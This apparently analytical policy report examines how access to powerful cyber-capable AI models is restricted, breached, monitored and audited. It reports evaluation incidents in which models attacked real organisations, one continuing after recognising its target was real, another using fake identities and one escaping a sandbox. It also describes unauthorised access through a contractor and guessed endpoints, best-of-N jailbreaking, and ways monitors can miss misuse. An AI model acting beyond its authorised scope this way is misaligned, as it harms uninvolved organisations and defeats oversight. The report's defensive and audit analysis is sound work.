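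The main danger of a statute is that it will be slow or outdated. At the pace of progress that AISI has measured, a threshold that legislators write into law in January could cover every leading model by the following winter. A safer law would define the kind of harm that justifies a restriction and let the body revise its technical tests as models improve.

Officials also need an emergency power, because some dangers require action before a hearing can be held. The law could let officials restrict a model at once but end the restriction after, for example, ten days unless they publish their reasons and an independent test supports those reasons. Under that rule, Lutnick could still have acted on 12 June. By 22 June he would have had to show that Fable could do something dangerous that other available models could not, or let it return.

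### An independent organisation

A competent laboratory could probably have determined in a few days whether Fable had gone beyond GPT-5.5. War on the Rocks identifies the central failure of the episode as the lack of a trusted, standard process for testing the claim. An independent organisation could run such tests for every developer. It could also serve as the third party that the differential-access framework recommends for applicants who compete with the developer.

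A testing firm would need developers to provide models without safeguards and the government to share at least some intelligence. A firm that relies on Anthropic or OpenAI for most of its income may hesitate to recommend delaying a release, and one that relies on government contracts may hesitate to contradict officials. Funding testers through a levy on all developers, and having someone else assign them, would reduce both problems.

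An independent organisation has no voters and, unless a law grants it, no authority. Developers and ministers could ignore it if it only gave advice, but if its decisions were binding, a private group could keep a model from millions of people without a public mandate. It is therefore better suited to establishing facts than to making the final decision. A public body could use those facts to rule on restrictions, while developers continued to admit users under published criteria and rejected users could appeal to an outside body. Dividing the work takes longer, and each party could blame the others for a mistake, but it would have prevented one official from making the accusation, ruling on it and issuing the licences, as Lutnick did in June.

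### Laws, orders and agreements since June

As of early December, the US had no statute specifying who may restrict a frontier model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most relevant bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would have a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess developers. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

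The bill would therefore leave the final power with the office that issued the June order, but set a much higher threshold for using it. A few minor vulnerabilities that other models can also find would not come close to meeting it. Even Sacks's more alarming account might not be enough, since a single weapon-like capability is not necessarily an imminent catastrophe.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would decide |
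|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Signed; review is voluntary | Developers choose whether to submit a model, and agencies test it |
| Anthropic's commitments of 30 June | Agreed in return for the end of export controls | Commerce can require licences again |
| White House accord, September | Signed by six technology chiefs; voluntary | The companies, with internal and external auditors |
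| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House; sponsors revising it | The commerce secretary, informed by licensed assessors |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Developers would have to keep a means of shutting a model down |

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the September accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord left room for later regulation but relied mostly on voluntary steps, which fits Trump's preference for "self-policing". The accord would not stop the government from sending another letter like the one in June. The administration launched the Gold Eagle Initiative in July to bring government and industry together on cyber defence, but Ondrejka wrote in August that the initiative had not yet fixed the problem of access.

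OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, calls for governments to require developers, model hosts, and the businesses and people who use models to secure the systems they control. It also calls for public institutions strong enough to evaluate models before release, with support for independent assessment. These proposals are consistent with what Altman said in June, since they give governments a larger role in testing and security while asking them to get advanced AI into defenders' hands. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now support binding rules, but Anthropic has been more explicit that the government should be able to stop a release.

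Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers. The Commission can use them to keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but not to make an American company supply a model to a European hospital or to override a US export order. The UK has no comparable law. Although AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, British defenders lost access on 12 June along with everyone else.

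Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, effective in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. It also describes a new bipartisan caucus of more than two dozen House members that plans to help write AI laws and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

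Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless Congress overrode his veto, and he has resisted rules that might slow the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees room for the parties to cooperate but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Until Congress acts, developers will choose who can use their strongest models, and the administration can overrule them by letter as long as the courts allow it.

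## What a breach at a partner could expose

The head-start argument works only if the restriction holds while defenders make their repairs. But every organisation that gets access, whoever approves it, is another possible target for thieves. The damage from a theft depends on what they take, and a typical partner has some valuable things but not the most valuable one.

### Four things a thief could take

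Access to the model is the easiest thing to steal. A partner's staff use the model through a login or an access key, and anyone with a copy of the key may be able to send requests until someone notices. The developer can then cancel the key, but the thief will still have any exploits or details of flaws obtained in the meantime.

A partner also has a list of unpatched flaws in its own products, often with an input that proves each flaw or a working exploit. A thief who copies this list needs no AI system to use it. Nobody can recall the copy, but it loses value as users install patches. AI developers probably hold the largest lists, so a breach at one could expose more flaws than a breach at almost any partner. Anthropic alone has thousands of open-source findings that maintainers have not patched, and many more candidates waiting for review.

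Developers and partners also hold the search tools they have each built around the model, such as prompts and test environments. A thief can use these tools with a different model, so they become more useful as open-weight models improve. Google's discovery of exploit_agent showed that attackers already build such systems. Anthropic has also published an outline of its method, so stolen tools would mostly save a skilled attacker time.

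Losing the model weights would be much worse. Anyone with a copy can run the model indefinitely without the refusals that depend on the developer's servers, and can remove the remaining refusals through further training. Partners don't normally have the weights, but a cloud company that runs the model on its own machines does. A company such as Amazon can be both a partner and a host, in which case its data centres need much stronger protection than its security team's laptops.

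| What a thief takes | Who normally holds it | Likely harm | Can the loss be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer and any cloud company that hosts the model | Very high: lasting use without the developer's controls | No |
| List of unpatched flaws | Partners for their own products, maintainers for theirs, the developer for its searches | High, especially if the list includes exploits | Only by patching, and only on machines that install the patch |
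| Use of the model | Partners, contractors and evaluators, through accounts and keys | Moderate if brief, high if nobody notices for months | Yes, except for what the thief has already obtained |
| Search tools | Whoever built them | Low to moderate, depending on the models the thief can use | No, but others can build similar tools anyway |

The order of the two middle rows can reverse. Someone who secretly misuses an account for three months could do more harm than someone who steals a list of ten flaws in a program that hardly anyone runs.

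Anthropic treats theft of its weights as a serious risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that the company delayed training a new base model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft. In the filing, made in October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic also warns about state-sponsored hackers, employees under outside pressure and job applicants using false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These warnings are weak evidence, since companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings, but the delay is stronger evidence because Anthropic lost time against its competitors.

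### The Discord group that reached Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview without permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, citing an anonymous person familiar with the matter and documentation Bloomberg had seen.

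The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. They use bots to search GitHub and other sites for details that developers have left unprotected. A longer extract from the report in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* describes two things that helped them reach Mythos Preview:

- One person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for another company, and had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software for that work.
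- A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers on training, had revealed the format Anthropic used for the online locations of its models. The group used this to guess where Mythos Preview was.

For security reasons, Bloomberg did not name the company that had employed the contractor. Its source said the group wanted to play with new models and had not sent Mythos Preview any requests about cybersecurity. Members had asked it to do things like build simple websites, partly to avoid being noticed by Anthropic. The source also claimed that the group could use a number of other unreleased Anthropic models. The group reportedly still had access two days later, when *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarised the report.

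Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of access beyond that environment, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. The company does not seem to have published its findings, so the public has only the source's word that the group did nothing harmful, and the source has an obvious reason to say so. Anthropic should be able to check the claim against its request records.

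Later accounts add more interpretation than fact. Shane Fry, technology chief of RunSafe Security, says in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the users reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". If so, the system checked whether users were allowed to use Anthropic's models but not whether they were allowed to use Mythos. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used the contractor's credentials, but Bloomberg's text is less clear on this. Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), found the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness" because it needed only a contractor, predictable addresses and shared credentials.

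The incident shows that vetting partners is not enough if suppliers can reach the same model by another route. Anthropic had carefully chosen about 50 organisations, but people it had never considered were using the model within a day. Keeping an address secret is also a poor substitute for checking permissions. Anthropic's statement suggests that it learned of the access from a report rather than its own monitoring.

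Bloomberg's account does not point to a failure at any Glasswing partner, so it is not evidence about the security of Cisco or JPMorganChase. The group also did not obtain the model's weights. It sent requests to a model running on someone else's servers, and Anthropic could stop those requests.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. China may well have tried, but the forum's success is weak evidence that China got in, because the group had help from someone with legitimate access to Anthropic's systems. A foreign intelligence service would have had to recruit or impersonate such a person, or find another way in.

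In October, outsiders again got into some of Anthropic's systems through a supplier. They used a weakness in another company's business software to reach data in the sales, human resources and IT systems, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026). Anthropic said the intruders did not reach customers' messages, its source code or its model weights, and that it cut off their access the same day.

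AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary based on a single source, says the intruders were researchers from an organisation called Cathedral, who used an AI agent and reported what they found. It also says Anthropic's monitoring noticed some of their activity before the researchers reported it. If that is right, detection worked better than it seems to have in April, though on different systems. The episode also suggests that Anthropic keeps its weights separate from its office software, but the researchers may not have tried to reach the weights.

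### Two earlier leaks of knowledge about flaws

Since 2008, Microsoft has run the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which is rather like a partner consortium. Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws in its products shortly before releasing the patches, so that they can update their antivirus and firewall products to block attacks from the day the patches come out.

In May 2025, at a hacking contest in Berlin, a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, and later said that attackers had tried to exploit the flaws as early as 7 July. The patches were incomplete, and within weeks attackers had broken into hundreds of organisations, including the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile.

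Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, the group that ran the contest, told Reuters that MAPP members had received notice of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The attacks also began on 7 July. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked the details, but Microsoft has not published proof that anyone did. The timing is consistent with a leak, but also with an attacker finding the flaws independently, perhaps after hearing that someone had broken into SharePoint at the contest.

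Microsoft changed the programme anyway, confirming in August 2025 that it had stopped giving early samples of attack code to members in countries, including China, whose laws require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Anthropic has a similar reason for refusing an organisation that could be compelled to hand over its access. Microsoft had established one earlier leak in 2012, when it expelled the Chinese firewall maker Hangzhou DPTech for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

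A dishonest MAPP member can leak a list of vulnerabilities across Microsoft's products. A Glasswing partner mostly searches its own software, so its list covers much less, unless other members have shared their findings with it. A security vendor that searches hundreds of clients' systems is closer to a MAPP member in how much it could expose, and so is the developer. If MAPP did leak, the case also shows how hard it is to identify who was responsible when many members receive the same information.

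The second precedent caused far more documented harm. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing attack tools that researchers and news organisations traced to the NSA. The US government has never publicly explained how the group got them. On 14 April 2017 the group published several exploits for Windows, including EternalBlue, which let an attacker take over a machine across a network.

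Microsoft had already released a patch on 14 March. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry malware used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The UK's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, and that every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. In June, another piece of malware, NotPetya, used the same exploit and caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion.

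The NSA had kept the flaw secret for years to use it, whereas Glasswing partners look for flaws to fix them. Their lists should therefore go out of date much faster. But WannaCry did its damage after the patch came out, so a list can remain dangerous long after maintainers have released patches for everything on it. The Shadow Brokers also published finished exploits, which other attackers could adapt without repeating the NSA's work. A partner's list is therefore more dangerous if it includes an exploit for every flaw than if it includes only descriptions.

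### The chance of at least one breach

Lindner thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, and each new member would make a leak more likely.

Suppose each partner has a 1% chance per year of a breach that exposes its access or its findings, and that breaches at different partners are independent. The chance that all *n* partners avoid a breach for a year is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 39% for Glasswing's original 50 or so partners, and 87% for the roughly 200 that Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) counted after the June expansion.

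| Yearly chance for each partner | At least one breach among 50 | At least one breach among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

Nobody has published breach rates for these programmes, so the 1% annual rate per partner is only an assumption. Large technology companies may have a lower rate and small utilities a higher one. The risk also falls over a shorter period. Over a six-month head start, a 1% annual rate gives a 22% chance of at least one breach among 50 partners and a 63% chance among 200.

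These percentages include breaches that vary widely in seriousness. A new partner adds another set of logins and another list of flaws, but normally no new copy of the weights. Expanding Glasswing from 50 to 200 members therefore made it more likely that someone would gain unauthorized access to the model, but changed the risk of weight theft much less. Each partner also holds only some of the flaws found. If 200 partners held equal shares, one breach would expose half a percent of all the flaws they had found.

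Many partners use the same cloud companies, login services and contractors, so their breaches are not independent. Suppose half of each partner's 1% risk comes from its own mistakes, and the other half from a single supplier that all 200 use. The chance of at least one breach in a year is then 63%, compared with 87% if breaches were independent. The average number of exposed partners stays at about two a year, but in one year out of 200 the supplier fails and exposes all of them at once. With independent breaches, even 20 in the same year would practically never happen.

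So something may go wrong less often than the 87% suggests, but the worst year could still be worse than it implies. The leak that helped the Discord group is an example of a shared weakness, since Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, open-source software that connects other programs to AI models.

Several companies joined both Glasswing and OpenAI's programme, so an intruder at one of them might reach models from both developers. Irregular has also tested models for both. A count of partners leaves out contractors and evaluators, even though the April group got in through one of these. Adding fifty such suppliers, each with the same 1% risk, would raise the chance of at least one breach from 87% to 92%.

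### Models that attacked real organisations by mistake

Even without a theft, an organisation with access can cause harm if the model attacks systems outside its task. This happened several times in 2026 during tests that outside evaluators had built or run.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's July review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been working on capture-the-flag exercises, where they had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular had built the test environment. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them with it.

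In the most serious case, a fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where it was available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In a third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

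The models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

The three models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on but then convinced itself otherwise. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

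By September the company had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations. This is a shared-supplier failure like the one in the calculation, because one misunderstanding affected several tests and models.

However, one supplier's test environments cannot be the whole explanation. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub during a July evaluation by AISI. Anthropic called the model's conduct severe. Also in July, OpenAI's models used a zero-day to break out of an isolated environment and reach Hugging Face, so they didn't need an open connection.

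Anthropic has given two accounts of what caused its own incidents. In its July post, it said that many factors had contributed and that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. In its IPO filing, as Hindustan Times reports it, the company blamed an error by the testing partner. The newspaper wrongly says the incidents had not been disclosed before, but it also reports that, according to the filing, the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Someone watching the runs live would have had many hours to stop them.

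The test models in these incidents ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic puts on its public models, and the company says those safeguards would have blocked the models' actions. Programmes such as Daybreak Red deliberately relax some of the same safeguards for approved users, so a penetration tester who gives a model a vague target could cause the same kind of accident at an unrelated company.

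OpenAI reported that in its own tests, GPT-6 Cyber had an out-of-scope rate of 0.07%, against 5.51% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but if these rates are shares of tasks, a firm that ran 1,000 tasks a week with GPT-6 Cyber could still expect it to go beyond its scope about 36 times a year. Most of these events might be trivial. The rate does not distinguish reading the wrong file from breaking into the wrong company.

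Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, an even lower rate. The two companies counted different things, so the figures do not show whose models are safer. Anthropic's count includes only runs that got into a real organisation, and most of its runs may have had no route to the internet.

### What partners can do

A partner can limit the damage from a stolen login by giving few people access and issuing short-lived credentials. Developers already require some of this, along with identity checks and, in some tiers, approved networks. The partner should also grant permission for each model separately, so that someone evaluating an older model cannot reach a newer one by changing the model name. Contractors should lose access the day their work ends. Someone at the partner must be able to shut off every account at any hour, and should practise doing so before an emergency.

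A partner can best protect its list of unfixed flaws by keeping it short. A partner that finds 100 serious flaws a month and takes three months to fix each one has about 300 unfixed flaws at any time. If it fixes each one in a month, it has about 100, so a thief would get a third as many. Giving each product team only the flaws in its own product further limits what a thief could take. Exploits need stricter protection than descriptions of flaws, and a partner can avoid writing an exploit when a simpler proof would convince the engineers fixing the flaw.

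Copies of the findings also exist outside the partner's systems. The prompts and answers from a search may describe the same flaws as the final report, so a partner should know how long the developer keeps them. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, which should leave less for a thief to take from the developer. Partners can also place a different invented flaw in each team's list. If an outsider tries to use one, the partner knows that the list has leaked and roughly where from.

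Before hiring a supplier, a partner should ask which of its systems the supplier can access and which other programme members use the same supplier. Avoiding a shared supplier is often impractical because there are only a few large cloud companies. The partner can still keep the supplier's accounts separate from the model and the findings, so that a breach of payroll or sales software exposes neither.

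To keep the model within its task, a partner can apply the lessons Anthropic drew from its own incidents. Staff should test every route to the internet before a run starts and not rely on a supplier's assurance that the environment is isolated. The instructions should name the systems the model may attack and tell it to stop if it reaches anything else. But Opus 4.7 kept going after it recognised that a target was real, so the network also has to block traffic to every other system. Runs that last a day or more also need someone on duty who can end them. The partner should agree in advance who will tell the owner of any system the model reaches by mistake.

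## How use can be monitored and audited

Outsiders usually cannot see whether a partner takes such precautions or whether a developer enforces its published rules. Monitoring, audits and public reports each provide part of this information.

| | Who looks | At what | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer or the cloud company that runs the model, mostly with software | Requests, answers and actions, as they happen or soon after | The developer, and sometimes the customer |
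| Audit | Someone independent of the developer and its customers | Records and controls, including the monitoring itself | Whoever ordered the audit, and the public if the terms allow it |
| Public reporting | The developer, which chooses what to publish | Totals and selected cases | Everyone |

If a penetration tester uses a model against the wrong company by mistake, monitoring may catch the error during the run. An audit would check how many similar mistakes the monitoring missed and what the developer did about the ones it caught. A public report might give the number of such mistakes for the year. Developers already do a lot of monitoring and some public reporting, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published an independent audit of its access programme.

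### What an audit would have to examine

An auditor needs to see refused applications as well as approved ones to judge admissions decisions. They could ask why Anthropic rated an attack on each of twenty partners as potentially catastrophic, then look at twenty similar organisations that it turned down or never answered. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that it had told the US government which partners were taking part in the preview, but a list of partners doesn't show whom OpenAI left out, or why.

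An auditor checking how the model was used has to compare each session with the system owner's written permission for the test, because the wording of a request is not enough to tell whether it was legitimate. OpenAI lets approved partners use its models in managed services, so one partner's access may cover work for many clients, and the auditor would have to match each job to the right client.

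For unpatched flaws, the auditor mainly needs the dates when the model reported the flaw, a person confirmed it, the maintainer heard about it and a fix came out. The auditor also needs to know who could read the details in the meantime.

The audit should also cover the developer's own use, since its staff can work with a model before any partner does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in its own systems, including the infrastructure that trains its models. In controlled tests, agents combined several vulnerabilities to escape isolated environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI says it then patched software, tightened network restrictions and reported problems to maintainers and vendors. An auditor could check whether OpenAI sent those reports, because a developer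 that finds a flaw in someone else's product could keep it secret.

Finally, the auditor would review removals of access, checking whether a large customer and an individual researcher who broke the same rule lost the same access, and whether their keys stopped working. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, so its internal records may be the only evidence of how it uses that power.

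### How a request becomes a record

Anthropic first checks use with classifiers, which can block a request or an answer immediately. But some misuse can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Spying and extortion campaigns also tend to become apparent only across many requests.

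For this reason Anthropic began on 9 June, two months after outsiders reached Mythos Preview, to require 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models, including Fable. The rule applies on every platform that offers them. The stored data then goes through these steps:

1. Automated systems search it for signs of harm.
2. If they flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may read it. By default, nobody else at Anthropic can.
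3. A log records each time a reviewer opens the data, and reviewers cannot alter or suppress the entry.
4. After 30 days the system deletes the data, unless the safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

The access log would be especially useful to an auditor because it should show who read a customer's findings, even if that person wanted to hide it. A bigger problem is that ordinary sessions are deleted after 30 days, so an auditor who comes once a year would find only about 8% of them, plus any that the monitoring had already flagged. The records of any misuse that the monitoring missed in the other eleven months would be gone. To cover a whole year, the auditor would have to take a sample every month.

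The records are also spread across several companies. When a customer uses the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google keeps the retained data. An auditor of Anthropic's programme may therefore need cooperation from these companies, which are also Glasswing partners.

### Customers whose data Anthropic does not keep

Some organisations had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts or answers. The June rule let them use Fable and Mythos only if they gave up that protection for the work in question. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, an administrator turns on retention for one workspace and accepts additional terms. Until then, any request from that workspace to these models returns an error. Retention covers only later requests, and the organisation's other workspaces keep their old settings.

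Some customers disliked the 30-day retention rule. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* warned that privileged legal communications and medical records would sit on Anthropic's servers for at least a month. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a commenter in the thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* objected that Anthropic promised deletion only "in almost all cases", since "almost" could allow many exceptions. The exceptions are indeed open-ended, because a safety investigation has no fixed length. But the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe publicly supported the rule, and another copy of the thread reproduces their statements.

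Anthropic has since relaxed the rule for some Fable customers. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can temporarily use Fable without data retention in their internal business applications. They are supposed to move later to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that combines automated monitoring with the option to store the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The live classifiers still screen all their traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it.

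This exception names only the Fable models, although the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* includes Mythos. Customers using Mythos, the more permissive model, therefore still leave a 30-day record, which seems appropriate. CX Today also advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers logs, metadata and safety signals. Keeping these records would help auditors. Metadata, for example, can show that an account sent ten thousand requests in one night without revealing what they contained.

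OpenAI is working on something similar, according to CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*. The data would stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Software would look for patterns across interactions, but OpenAI's staff could not read the stored content even after an alarm.

Letting a customer hold the only keys to its sessions protects honest customers well, but it would also let a dishonest customer judge whether an alarm about its own use was false. Someone else therefore has to decide, and the contract could give an independent auditor the right to read flagged sessions. The parties would need to agree on this before the first alarm, since a customer with something to hide would be unlikely to agree afterwards.

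### Checks during high-risk work

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports the controls that OpenAI lists for Daybreak. Of these, only monitoring produces new evidence of what approved users do with the model.

OpenAI added repeated checks during work with GPT-6 Cyber. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a user asks for high-risk behaviour. OpenAI also monitors the model itself for rule-breaking.

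Repeated checks are useful because a long task can start harmlessly and become dangerous later. OpenAI tested its protections in a controlled laboratory with Dragos, a company that secures industrial control systems. The requests in the test progressed from exploring a network to extracting sensitive data and then to unauthorised actions on devices. Exploring the network is normal in an authorised test, so a check made only at that point would give little reason to stop the run.

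A check-in is weaker if it relies on the model to report honestly, because a model may continue after recognising that its target is real, as Opus 4.7 did. Software that separately monitors the model's actions does not depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI says it monitors for actions outside the user's authorisation, which could provide such a check, and recommends that people oversee high-risk work.

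Auditors could also place traps in a customer's test environment. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's 0.07% out-of-scope rate for GPT-6 Cyber comes from a test with a honeypot, in this case a service that the model could attack but was not permitted to. With the safety instructions that OpenAI uses in deployment, the model left the service alone every time. An auditor who set a similar trap would know in advance that any attack on it was out of scope, which is rarely so clear in a real session.

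### What a hash can prove

The hashes that Anthropic published in April, in place of details about unpatched flaws, work like this:

1. The finder writes a document that describes the flaw.
2. A standard program turns the document into a short string of characters, the hash. Changing a single letter in the document produces a completely different hash.
3. The finder publishes the hash and keeps the document secret.
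4. Once a fix is out, the finder publishes the document. Anyone can run the same program on it and compare the two hashes.

If the document's hash matches the published one, the finder had that exact document when the hash was published, because no known practical method can produce a different document with the same hash under a modern hash function. The document should include a long random number so that an outsider can't work out the flaw by hashing likely descriptions until one matches. The date is only as trustworthy as the place where the hash appeared, so an independent archive is better than a page that the finder can edit.

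A match between a hash and a revealed document does not prove that the flaw is real. Someone could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the fifty correct ones, so readers should compare the number of hashes published with the number of documents revealed. Anthropic promised to reveal the specifics after a fix is in place, so a document could stay secret for years if nobody repairs the flaw. An auditor could read such documents confidentially.

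A hash also does not show that the finder told the maintainer promptly or kept the details from others. Comparing its publication date with another record can reveal a delay. If a finder published a hash on 7 April and the maintainer first heard of the flaw on 20 June, the finder waited at least 74 days.

Developers could use hashes for other records too. If OpenAI published a hash of its list of Daybreak members every month, an auditor could tell if the company later deleted an embarrassing name, but not if it had never listed the name.

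Some outside checks don't require hashes. VulnCheck compares Anthropic's public ledger with CVE records, security advisories and changes to the Linux kernel, and has noticed an apparent error that inflates the number of findings marked as disclosed. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, which makes it harder to follow. These checks are valuable, but they cover only information that is already public.

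### How many sessions an auditor must read

An auditor with access to stored sessions cannot read them all, so they have to sample. Suppose misuse occurs in a fraction *p* of sessions and the auditor picks *n* sessions at random. The chance that none of them contains misuse is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that chance must be 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, *n* is very close to 3/*p*.

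| Misuse occurs in | Random sessions to review | Time needed at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 sessions | About 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 sessions | About 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 sessions | About 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

One person could do 500 hours of reading in about three months, but 5,000 hours would take about two and a half years. By then, the result would describe models no longer in use.

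An audit that finds no misuse is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an auditor reads 3,000 sessions from a programme with a million sessions a month and sees no misuse, there could still be several hundred cases that month. This assumes that the auditor recognises all the misuse they read. An auditor who recognises only half of it must read twice as many sessions to reach the same confidence.

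Auditors can read far fewer sessions if a classifier first flags those likely to involve misuse. In a hypothetical set of a million sessions, 100 involve misuse, and a classifier flags 10,000 sessions, including 80 of those 100. One in 125 flagged sessions then involves misuse, so an auditor would need to read about 370 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, compared with about 30,000 sessions chosen at random. Any classifier whose flagged sessions have a higher rate of misuse than the full set will reduce the reading.

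Reading only flagged sessions reduces the auditor's work but misses the other 20 cases, which are scattered among the 990,000 sessions that the classifier did not flag. The auditor would have to read about 140,000 of those sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. An audit limited to flagged sessions can therefore show how the developer handles them, but it provides almost no evidence of how many cases the classifier misses.

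Creating some misuse on purpose is an easier way to measure how much the monitoring misses. The auditor could run 100 sessions that break the rules in an isolated environment, with the agreement of the developer's management but without the knowledge of its monitoring staff. If the monitoring catches all 100, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 97% of misuse of that type. A clever attacker may behave differently from the auditor, so the tests need to vary. In a similar exercise, OpenAI recently stress-tested its monitors with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

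Reviewing sessions one at a time can miss an attack that somebody has divided into fifty harmless-looking requests and sent in different sessions. The auditor should therefore read everything retained for a few accounts, starting with those that have the most permissive access.

### The dispute over Daybreak Blue

Monitoring and auditing require someone to store and read security researchers' work, and many researchers object to this. A penetration tester may have promised a client complete secrecy, and a session can contain the client's code, an unpatched flaw and a working exploit.

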